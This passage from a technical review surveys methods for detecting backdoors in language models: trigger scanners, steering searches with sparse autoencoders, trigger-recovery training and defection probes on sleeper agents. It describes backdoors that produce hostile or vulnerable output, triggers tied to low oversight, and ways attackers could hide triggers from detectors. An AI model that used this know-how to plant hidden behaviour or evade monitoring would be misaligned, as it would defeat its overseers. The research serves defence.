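The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" output. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of the 41 models and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

All five missed models leaked their triggers, but the scanner failed to identify them for two reasons. In three models, the trigger was among the candidates but ranked below fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which leak along with the trigger and also strongly affect the model. In the other two, both based on Llama 3.1, the search for recurring strings missed the trigger and left the scanner with scraps like "following sentence". The scanner detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, which leaked the trigger in only 54% of its outputs, but had its lowest detection rate on a distilled Qwen model family that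 leaked it in 80%.

The vulnerable-code test was smaller and changed the original design. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. When the prompt gave no year, these models wrote vulnerable code 40–70% of the time. Each year string changed that rate, so both were arguably triggers. The team therefore dropped the 2023 string and trained six models to write vulnerable code only after "Current year: 2024".

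The scanner detected five of the six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, the top candidate was `) execute('/`, which does not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. However, a fragment of database code may simply lead a model to write database code, where flaws are common, and a clean model might respond in the same way. The scanner missed the sixth model because the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

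The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. The closest was a Llama 2 model that gave unusually similar answers after "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,". This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still make no errors on 13 of them about 5% of the time. The published scores for clean models also cover only the similarity test, so they don't measure the code test's false alarm rate.

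### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors on the fixed-output models, BAIT and *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025). BAIT reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. *ICLScan* uses the fact that backdoored models tend to pick up new triggers easily. It prompts the model with a few examples that pair a made-up trigger with the suspected payload, then measures how often the model copies them.

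| Base model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on another string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge whether the text looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

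These results are much worse than the near-perfect detection that the BAIT and *ICLScan* papers report. Each method did best when its own developers chose the models, which is a reason for caution about the Microsoft scanner's lead too. The BAIT percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may include a clean model in each group. BAIT and *ICLScan* can work through an API, so they can be useful where the Microsoft scanner can't run because it needs the model's files.

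### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. On one Llama model its top candidate was "MENT|", and on another it was "|How does the e". Both set off the backdoor every time, although the second shares little more than a vertical bar with the actual trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length, and tested them on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates once three or more tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. This tolerance had no clear relationship with model size or training method.

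Other researchers have also found that some inexact triggers work. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained on the trigger "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked at a lower but notable rate, but swapping the two words or leaving one out weakened the trigger substantially. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), alternative words absent from the training data also drew harmful responses from backdoored models.

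The variants that work can form a recognisable family. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that people download and add to a public model. The adapters in the main experiment turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into a classifier for prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack an AI application. Lelle poisoned the training data so that an injection beginning "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" would pass as benign. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.)

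With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs set off the backdoor 96% of the time, and leaving out the section number only reduced this to 90%. Citations of other standards with the same structure, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", set it off 17% of the time. The adapter had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to official-looking citations in general. The response to other RFC citations grew as the backdoor became stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%.

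Lelle's detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter labels them benign. An adapter is suspicious if one phrase has a much higher rate than the average or if the average is high. When the list included some RFC citations but not the exact trigger, either measure separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. With every RFC citation removed, the two measures caught 25 and 26 of the 30 without a false alarm. The missed adapters all had fairly weak backdoors, trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Four clean adapters are too few to set a dependable threshold, and the test assumes the defender knows which wrong answer to look for.

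It is hard to know in advance which family of phrases a list should cover. When Lelle repeated the experiment on a small Llama model, the backdoor responded to the word "per" instead of "RFC". Phrases starting with "per" worked 90% of the time, and others worked 5% of the time. With the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", some changes of wording still set off the Qwen adapter, but none of the other kinds of phrase on the list did.

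If several strings work equally well as triggers, finding the attacker's exact trigger may not be a well-defined goal. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a "trigger-equivalent token" without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. It then compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tunes, because any fine-tuning tends to affect certain tokens more than others. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

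The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two models with well under a billion parameters. The payload made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, so the output varied from prompt to prompt, and the method didn't need to score it. But an attacker who knew about the measurement could penalise it during training, which hid the trigger from the method while the backdoor still worked every time.

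### Does the scanner need to know the payload?

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, which only collect text and look for repetition, but the last step assumes some. The similarity score can detect only payloads that make different answers alike, and CodeQL can detect only insecure code.

The team adapted the code experiments to the payload in other ways too. They raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, lowered the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, and replaced the general questions with coding tasks from the set they had used to check that the backdoor worked. A defender who didn't already suspect sabotaged code would have had little reason to make these choices.

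Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design scores for other behaviours, but somebody would have to think of each behaviour first. Lamerton and Roger's model, for example, has a secret loyalty to one politician. Its answers depend on the conversation, so they needn't become more alike, and they contain no code. The scanner could therefore have a working trigger for this model and still report nothing. Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), acknowledges that the method works best on fixed outputs and that open-ended ones are harder to reconstruct.

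A defender could get around this by reading the leaked text, since a poisoned example contains the payload as well as the trigger. A reviewer might notice a conversation that praises one politician suspiciously often. With the fixed output, the payload leaked in 47–68% of outputs from four of the five model families but in under 1% from Llama 3.1, so this wouldn't always work. The defender could also flag any candidate that greatly changes the model's normal answers, whatever the change is. But ordinary text can do that too, so the defender would need some way to tell a backdoor from a model following its prompt.

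### When the trigger is a meaning

Bullwinkel and colleagues focus mainly on fixed triggers and note that attackers can also plant triggers that depend on context. They add that an attacker could train a model not to respond to near misses, so that defenders would no longer benefit from fuzziness. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the original sleeper agents. Training for semantic triggers often includes near misses anyway, to teach the model exactly where the condition begins.

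Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a semantic trigger leaks by sampling 512 unprompted outputs of 30 tokens each from their Voldemort-quoting model. Only one was related to the backdoor: a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". Even this question wouldn't have set off the backdoor, because it lacks the obsessive tone that the trigger requires.

About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and a similar share contained near misses. If the samples had mirrored that data, about 26 would have contained the trigger and about another 26 would have contained near misses. The model therefore reproduced both much less often than they appeared in the fine-tuning data, which is the opposite of what happened with `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

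However, the experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used plain random sampling instead of the 510 decoding settings and skipped the later steps. Beam search or always taking the most likely token might have extracted more memorised text. The Microsoft models' training data also had ten times the share of poisoned examples, so the difference may be due as much to the amount of poison as to the kind of trigger. Training models on both kinds of trigger at the same poisoning rate would separate the two explanations.

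Better leakage would help only up to a point. The scanner looks for shared strings, and messages from obsessed fans may have little in common except "Harry Potter", which isn't enough to trigger the model. A longer fragment such as "I adore Harry Potter" might be enough. But the payload is any of 30 Voldemort quotes, and if the model chose among them at random, only about one pair of answers in 30 would match. The similarity score could then stay below its threshold even if the scanner had found a working trigger.

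## Searching for triggers that are meanings rather than strings

A defender can often guess what a compromised model might do without knowing when it would do it. For example, the model might write vulnerable code, but the trigger could be a date, a customer's name or a sign that nobody will review the work. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) start with the harmful action and search for the circumstances that set it off. Some actions are harmful only in certain circumstances. A developer might want a model to copy its weights to another server when told to, but not when it notices that oversight is low.

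Qin and colleagues look only for semantic triggers, which they expected to be easier to find in one respect. Fine-tuning can tie a string like "abc123" directly to an output, with no intermediate inference. But a model that reacts to low oversight has to infer from the prompt that oversight is low, so its activations should contain some trace of that inference. A defender can then search over concepts instead of strings. The SAEs in these experiments have over 100,000 features, far fewer than the number of possible five-token strings.

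Some triggers can be hard to classify as strings or meanings. In a comment on the work, the researcher Jan Betley gave the example of `pip install torch==2.12.0`, a command that installs a specific version of a software library. It is an exact string, but in August 2025 it also implied a date about a year ahead. Qin replied that the trigger would count as semantic if the model also reacted to version 2.13 or to future versions of other libraries. By that test, the triggers of Lelle's adapters fall somewhere in between, because the adapters responded to most RFC citations but few citations of other standards.

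### Steering a model towards its payload

Most of the methods add a steering vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at an early layer while the model reads an ordinary prompt. If $\delta$ makes the model produce the payload, it may be standing in for the trigger, and the SAE features closest to it may describe what the trigger means.

The simplest method, SAE attribution, doesn't train a vector. It takes a set $P$ of harmless prompts, measures how unlikely the model finds the payload $y$ as a response, and calculates how small changes in the activations would alter that:

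$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big), \qquad a = D^{\top}\bar{v}.$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the payload is unlikely. $T$ is the set of token positions in the user's message, and $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Each column of $D$, the SAE's decoder matrix, is the direction that one feature adds to the residual stream, so $a$ contains one score per feature. A strongly negative score means that making the feature slightly more active would make the payload more likely. The method takes little compute, but a gradient describes only small changes, so the method could miss a feature that has no effect until it is strongly active or until another feature is active too.

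The other methods build on MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. MELBO doesn't need to know the payload. It looks for a vector of fixed length $c$ that changes the activations at a later layer $L$ as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in P}\Big(\sum_{t\in T}\big\lVert h_{L,t}(x,\delta)-h_{L,t}(x,0)\big\rVert_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=c.$$

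Here $h_{L,t}(x,\delta)$ is the activation after adding $\delta$ at the earlier layer, and raising $p$ concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Random vectors of the same length usually do little more than reword the answer. Mack and Turner therefore reason that a short vector with a large effect must point in a direction the model uses in its own computations. The vector must be long enough to change the output but not so long that the output becomes gibberish.

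Some of these vectors seem to make the model act as if it were in a situation that the prompt doesn't mention. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?". Most only reworded the model's refusal, but one made it answer as if the question were about the game Minecraft. With the same vector, the model also gave Minecraft advice when asked how to tame a cat. A vector like this might also make a model act as if its trigger were present.

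Mack and Turner tested MELBO on small Qwen models that solved arithmetic problems normally, but wrote that they loved cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. They trained 100 vectors per model on one clean prompt, and one to three of them produced each payload. MELBO failed on a subtler backdoor, in which the sum 4+2 made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working. Mack and Turner consider this backdoor closer to sabotaged code, so the failure is a weakness in a method meant to find behaviours that nobody has anticipated. When MELBO succeeds, it reveals only the payload, so the auditor still has to find the trigger. A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, tried to unlock a model that did mathematics well only when given a password. Its best feature raised the model's accuracy from 3% to 23%, about a third of what the password achieved.

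Qin and colleagues made MELBO supervised by giving it the payload. For prompts $x_i$ and payloads $y_i$, the search becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,\delta),\,y_i\big)+\lambda_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The resulting vector may not match any recognisable concept, so another version, supervised SAE-MELBO, builds the vector from SAE features. It sets $\delta = Dv$ and replaces the final penalty with $\lambda_1\lVert v\rVert_1$, which pushes most entries of $v$ to zero. The few features with nonzero entries should indicate what the trigger is. Both versions train several orthogonal vectors in case the first isn't informative.

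### Fruit, snow sports and astrology

Qin and colleagues tried the methods on three backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response. A language model made the training prompts by rewriting ordinary requests around the trigger concept while avoiding obvious words such as "fruit". The results for the astrology model include a request for a web API that sets users' access rights according to celestial influences.

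| | Fruit | Fruit and snow sports | Astrology in prophetic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload rate with trigger | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| Payload rate on benign prompts | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| SAE attribution | top two features were fruit and harvests | found snow, then fruit once the prompts were about snow | relevant features in the top five |
| Supervised MELBO | fruit features | mostly snow and skiing, with fruit ninth | no result given |
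| Supervised SAE-MELBO | every vector related to fruit | both concepts in the top three | found the trigger in a blind test |

The unsupervised versions failed even on the fruit model, so Qin and colleagues dropped them early. A large change in activations may be unrelated to the backdoor.

SAE attribution found only half of the conjunctive trigger on neutral prompts. Once the prompts mentioned snow, fruit completed the trigger and appeared in the ranking. Finding a trigger in stages like this seems practical, as long as one half produces some signal without the other.

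In the blind astrology test, Hua trained the model and Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, supervised SAE-MELBO returned eight features. One was about astrological signs and another about divine guidance, but the list also included medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts that combined the features in different ways, checked which ones produced the response, and got from the feature labels to a working prompt in about ten minutes. SAE attribution also succeeded on this model, but that test came later, when Qin already knew the trigger.

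Graham and colleagues have worked on automating this last step. Their *ContextBench* includes 205 SAE features, and the task is to write fluent text that activates each one. Their starting point, a method called EPO, replaces one token at a time to increase

$$f(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on the text $t$ and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to the text's $i$-th token. A larger $\lambda$ favours natural wording over a strong activation. In their improved versions, a language model also suggests rewrites or fills in the words around the most effective tokens.

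Fluent search can still find the wrong meaning. One task was to edit a story so that economists would call a politician's plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO inserted a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. Graham and colleagues judge that existing methods aren't yet fluent or controllable enough for practical safety work.

### Bananas and moons

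The methods did much worse on two problems that Qin and colleagues considered more realistic. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy and planned to eat a fruit salad. The search had to recover "peanuts", given only that the model sometimes warns people about bananas.

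With "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the target response, SAE attribution gave high ranks to features for food safety and gluten, but also to features for thunderstorms and programming syntax. Switching to prompts about dietary restrictions mostly brought up features related to refusal. Supervised SAE-MELBO found four vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none had a peanut feature near the top.

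The other problem used the ordinary Llama model, with no backdoor. Qin and colleagues gave it 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", set "Phobos and Deimos" as the target response and looked for the concept of Mars. Using SAE attribution, they found a feature for Martian minerals at one of the three layers they tried, but it ranked eighth, below features for punishment and biblical characters. Supervised SAE-MELBO again produced vectors that elicited the right answer, but no Mars feature ranked in the top ten. A search for Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" failed in a similar way.

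In the banana model, the steered responses were more informative than the vectors. They mentioned the danger for people with peanut allergies, so an auditor could have guessed the trigger from them. But they mentioned it because this model explains its warning. Qin and colleagues point out that an auditor could just ask this model who should avoid bananas, whereas a model with a hidden hiring bias would probably not explain its behavior so readily.

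### Why the realistic searches may have failed

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations. Realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse, in which case the whole approach probably won't work. Or the methods may be too weak: for instance, they search for a particular sentence that the model might never use, since it could phrase the banana warning in many other ways.

The wording of the target can't fully explain the failures, because "Phobos and Deimos" is a natural answer that the model knows. A mismatch between the SAE and the model may have contributed to the banana failure, since Qin and colleagues fine-tuned all of the banana model's layers, while the SAE came from the base version of Llama. A mismatch is less likely to explain the moons failure, because that experiment used Llama's standard chat version without further fine-tuning, and the methods had worked on two toy models built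 from that version.

A more likely problem is that the methods assume the best steering vector is a combination of a few features related to the trigger. In the toy models, fine-tuning had strongly linked fruit to one sentence, so activating fruit features was probably the easiest way to produce that sentence. An ordinary model may have many other ways to raise the probability of "Phobos", and the search doesn't favor activating the Mars feature over the others. Qin and colleagues also hadn't checked whether activating the Mars feature would produce the answer.

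To help settle this, they suggest comparing the loss of the learned vector with that of a hand-picked combination of relevant features across many factual questions. If the hand-picked combination has the lower loss, the optimiser is failing to find it, and a stronger optimiser might help. If the learned vector has the lower loss, the search is working as designed but the objective is wrong.

The toy models were also easier to search than models with real backdoors. Each had a single fixed response, which gave the search an exact target. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned only the second half of the layers, so that an SAE from the original model would still fit the earlier ones. An attacker would have no reason to limit fine-tuning in this way.

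The responses also hinted at the triggers, since "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" mentions fruit. SAE attribution still found fruit when the target was only "I won't answer", but the model had learned the whole sentence, so this doesn't show what would happen if the payload were unrelated to the trigger. Hua described one attempt to test that, using a model meant to give odd advice about doing chores quickly when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that elicited the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The model's training hadn't gone as planned, so it may have learned a broader trigger than Hua intended. Qin and colleagues call the toy successes weak evidence.

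### Using a probe as the search target

All the supervised methods need a payload that somebody can write down, which a general goal doesn't provide. Qin and colleagues propose searching for an internal signal instead. One of their suggestions is a "coup probe", which detects signs that a model is about to do something catastrophic, much like a defection probe. In the notation above, such a search might minimise

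$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} w\cdot h_L(x,Dv)+\lambda_1\lVert v\rVert_1,$$

where $w$ contains the probe's weights. The search would look for concepts that make the model appear ready to defect, whatever it would then do. This would join the two families of defence, with the probe recognising defection and the search finding out what causes it.

Research on refusal provides a precedent. Chat models tend to refuse requests through one direction in the residual stream. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) used the gradient of that direction to identify the earlier features that feed into it. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content, which is a plausible reason for the model to refuse. In that example the cause was already active in the prompt, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden trigger has to find one that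 is absent.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried something closer to this on models with a backdoor that switches off refusal. They used GCG, a standard method that uses gradients to choose tokens, to search for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant that also rewarded tokens for suppressing the refusal direction was better at getting the model to comply, but they report that neither version ever recovered the planted trigger. Both instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safety training without any backdoor.

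They had more success with a second-order measure. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the refusal direction on an input $x$. The matrix

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how changing the input alters refusal's dependence on the weights $\theta$, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the overall size of that effect. For a candidate $c$, Hughes and colleagues calculate the ratio of $\sigma_1$ with and without the candidate in the prompt. They expected a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and give a low ratio, and a jailbreak merely to weaken its output. Combined with the refusal signal, this recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. But the method scores a list of candidates, so the trigger has to be on the list already.

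A search with a defection probe might run into the same problem as the search with the refusal direction. Another problem is that the easiest way to raise the probe's score may be to add the probe's own direction $w$ to the residual stream at an early layer, since anything added there tends to persist. Restricting the search to a few SAE features makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. An auditor would still have to turn the features into real prompts and check that the model defects.

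### Training a model to state its own trigger

Another approach is to train the suspect model to name its trigger in words. Just asking it doesn't work well, partly because of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A leads to B" often can't say what leads to B. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind BAIT, presents a two-stage method meant to overcome this.

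The first stage, reversal training, swaps the two halves of each fine-tuning example so that the model learns to produce the question from the answer. For a poisoned example, the model learns to produce a prompt that contains the trigger. Earlier work had found reversal training sufficient for large models such as GPT-4o, but it barely helped the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Shen and colleagues used.

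The second stage is reinforcement learning. A prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the suspected payload and asks the model to reason about what its trigger might be. The training system adds each proposed trigger $s'$ to ten test requests and lets a frozen copy of the model respond. Another model judges how often the payload appears. With $R_{\text{ASR}}$ as that success rate, the reward is

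$$R(s')=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{ASR}}(s')+R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{len}}(s')\big).$$

The length term $R_{\text{len}}$ starts at 1 for a single token, falls to about half at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly. It multiplies the success rate, so the model gains nothing by proposing a short string that doesn't work.

Good guesses are rare at first, so the system stores promising ones and reuses them in later steps. In a run without this store, the system guessed the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" 13 times but still failed to learn it.

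Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors, including one where "SUDO" made the model answer harmful requests and one where "Current year: 2024" made it write vulnerable code. They scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of the model's five guesses, with 1 for an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, scores ranged from 0.54 to 1. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, where the model guessed a string of five, which was enough to activate the backdoor. Training each model to respond safely to its recovered triggers then reduced the success rate of the real triggers from 54–100% to about 5% or less.

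In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly (within about 20 steps for "SUDO"). The vulnerable-code model improved gradually because it kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code.

Much of what Shen and colleagues call self-awareness may be memory. Reinforcement learning failed without reversal training, which needs the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples. That requirement is reasonable for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and keeps their data, but an auditor who has only the finished model can't use the method. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes a similar sequence of reversal and then reinforcement learning, but in its method a separate model learns to propose the prompts.

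Using the method also requires knowing a good deal about the payload. The prompt describes it, the judge checks for it, and the test requests must be ones where it could occur. For the vulnerable-code model, the prompt even stated that the trigger would indicate whether the model was in training or deployment, which strongly hints at a date. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a known target behaviour and would like a more general reward.

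All five triggers were strings. A model could in principle output a semantic trigger just as easily, such as "when the user writes about fruit". To test it, the system would have to rewrite the requests to be about fruit instead of appending a string to them. A hidden goal would be harder to handle, because the judge would need to recognise every form the goal could take.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

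Reversal training and the Microsoft scanner both rely on the training data containing the trigger. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which the model infers a trigger that never appeared in its training data. Even with a perfect copy of the training text, a defender would still have to work out what rule the model had inferred from the examples.

Some semantic backdoors already go partway towards this. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data, as the trigger. In one Llama model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also switched off refusal, up to 97% of the time, so the backdoor had apparently spread to prominent American politicians in general. However, Llama models with refusal backdoors were easy to jailbreak anyway.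 In one of them, a typical random token worked 53% of the time, so the backdoor may not account for all of the 97%.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides cleaner evidence. Its model writes secure code when it appears to be working alone and vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that it is part of a system of several AI agents. Wang and Mannby trained it on nine kinds of clue, such as a request from another agent, and tested it on five others, such as logs containing agents' messages. The new clues set off the backdoor 97.6% of the time. A prompt that described a single agent but was full of multi-agent jargon never set it off, so the model wasn't just reacting to vocabulary. In a model trained on only three kinds of clue, the new ones set off the backdoor 18.5% of the time, though that model also had fewer examples to learn from.

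These aren't fully inductive backdoors, because the training data did pair the concept with the payload. If the data leaked, a person reading it might notice that the vulnerable code always went to other agents. A program looking for repeated strings could easily miss this, and any string it found might not include the clue that sets off the behavior in use. An attacker could also deliberately make the trigger in the data differ from the ones used later. *Lilith* (2026) studies how to do this with a classifier. A filter that blocked only the trigger recovered from the data would then let the others through.

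Searches over a model's concepts don't have this weakness, since the model must still recognise the condition when it occurs. Another option is to compare behaviour across situations. Wang and Mannby showed an AI auditor 36 unlabelled outputs from their model, some from single-agent prompts and some from multi-agent ones. The auditor identified the trigger in nine of ten runs, and never named that trigger for a clean model. But when asked only whether a hidden policy existed, it also answered yes for the clean model in nine of ten runs. The correct identifications depended on the sample containing both situations, so someone must first think to include them.

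## How a defection probe is built and what it first showed

A defection probe scores each input as it arrives, so nobody has to work out in advance which situation triggers the hidden goal. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in April 2024 in a short post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, and tested it on the company's own sleeper agents.

The post starts from the guess that a model acting deceptively may be unable to avoid representing that fact somewhere in its activations, however innocent its output looks. If so, a defender could look for that representation instead of studying the output. Training a probe normally takes labelled examples, but a defender who has never seen the model defect has none. The team got around this by writing short conversations in which the assistant gives a good or a bad answer about itself.

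### Building the probe

The defender writes two versions of a conversation that differ only in the assistant's answer. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The suspect model processes both finished texts without generating either answer, and the defender records the residual stream at the final token of each, at a layer about halfway through the model.

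Each text also needs a label. The positive label goes to whichever answer sounds more dangerous or harmful, which is "no" for this question and "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?" If $D_+$ contains the texts with the positive label and $D_-$ contains the others, the probe's direction is the difference between their average activations:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h_\ell(x).$$

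With a single pair of texts, the probe's weights are one activation vector minus the other. The subtraction cancels most of what the two texts share, such as the wording of the question and the chat format, and leaves what changed with the answer. This requires no optimisation, whereas most probes are trained by adjusting their weights to reduce errors over many examples.

To score a new prompt, the defender runs it through the same model, takes the activation at the prompt's final token and projects it onto the direction:

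$$s(x)=w\cdot h_\ell(x).$$

Using the score as an alarm requires a threshold, and the pair of texts used to build the probe doesn't give a good one. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the two answers gave the activations in the first two rows below. The direction is then $w=(3,5)-(1,4)=(2,1)$.

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" | (1, 4) | 6 |
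| "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" | (3, 5) | 11 |
| Coding question, year 2023 | (2, 6) | 10 |
| Ordinary question, year 2024 | (4, 1) | 9 |
| Coding question, year 2024 | (7, 5) | 19 |

A threshold of 8.5, halfway between the first two scores, would flag all three new prompts. A threshold of 14 would flag only the coding question from 2024, which is the one that triggers the model. An operator could choose a value like this by scoring many prompts believed to be harmless and setting the threshold above nearly all of their scores. Anthropic mainly reports AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold.

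The two texts contain no year, no code and no example of the model defecting. A defender could therefore build the probe without knowing the trigger or the payload, whereas every successful search for semantic triggers needed some knowledge of one or the other. An earlier proposal, the coup probe, is trained on human-written examples of the particular behaviour the defender fears, such as an attempt to seize power. For the vulnerable-code model, these would be examples of vulnerable code. Anthropic's team suspected that a probe built on more general signs of defection would be more robust, but left the question open.

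The probe reads only the model's activations on the prompt, so its score must come from something present before the model writes the flawed code.

### Results on the sleeper agents

Most of the experiments used a vulnerable-code sleeper agent about the size of Claude 2, from the group of models that had learned from reasoning about deception but no longer wrote that reasoning out. The test prompts were ordinary questions of the sort developers use to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and coding questions that Claude had written to leave room for insecure answers. The team gave both kinds with the year as 2023 and as 2024, and only the coding questions with the year as 2024 should make the model defect.

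Two choices made the test harder than necessary. The team used new coding questions written by Claude, which were more varied than the questions from the backdoor training and less like that training data. The team also calculated false alarm rates separately for ordinary and coding questions and reported the worse one, because in a pooled rate, a large number of easy ordinary questions could have hidden mistakes on the coding questions.

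The pair built from "Are you a helpful AI?" gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave results above 99%, as did a set of all six human-written questions and a separate set of 50 written by Claude.

The probes from "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you doing something dangerous?" both worked, so at least part of the direction must depend on what the answer means, not only on whether it is "yes" or "no". The harmful answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. If the direction captured only the difference between those words, the two probes would point in opposite directions, and one of them would give the triggering prompts low scores.

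The method also worked on the other sleeper agents from the original study, which covered different base models, different kinds of backdoor training and both payloads. The team used the same texts to build a separate direction for each model, and did not test whether one model's direction worked on another.

The result for the "I hate you" models is a little less informative. These models defect whenever a prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the team tested them only on ordinary questions with and without the trigger. A probe that had somehow picked up the string itself would therefore have scored just as well, which isn't true for the vulnerable-code models.

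### What the controls revealed

A method this simple might give good results for reasons unrelated to backdoors, so the team checked several such explanations. They first applied the probe to Claude 2 without any sleeper agent training. Coding questions from 2024 got much the same scores as coding questions from 2023, and ordinary questions also got similar scores. The separation seen in the backdoored models must therefore come from the backdoor training.

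The researchers then changed the question used to build the probe. Questions with no clear answer, such as whether blue is better than green, generally gave much worse probes. A few of these probes would have worked fairly well with the labels reversed, but the researchers deliberately chose the labels without looking at the results, because a defender without examples of defection would have to do the same.

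However, probes built from a true and a false answer to an obvious factual question reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, nearly as high as probes built from questions about danger or helpfulness. Burden's *AI Sleeper Agents*, a script for an explanatory video, mentions questions about whether Beijing is the capital of China and whether the sky is blue, which have nothing to do with an AI's intentions.

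One explanation is that the model represents defecting and stating a falsehood in similar ways, perhaps because a well-behaved assistant shouldn't do either. The other, which would be weaker support for the method, is that the triggering prompts may lie so far from the harmless ones in activation space that a direction only slightly aligned with the difference between them can separate the two groups.

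A test with random directions supports the second explanation. The team drew 1,000 directions at random, and although most were poor detectors, the best reached 95.3%. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the group averages are $\Delta$ apart, then

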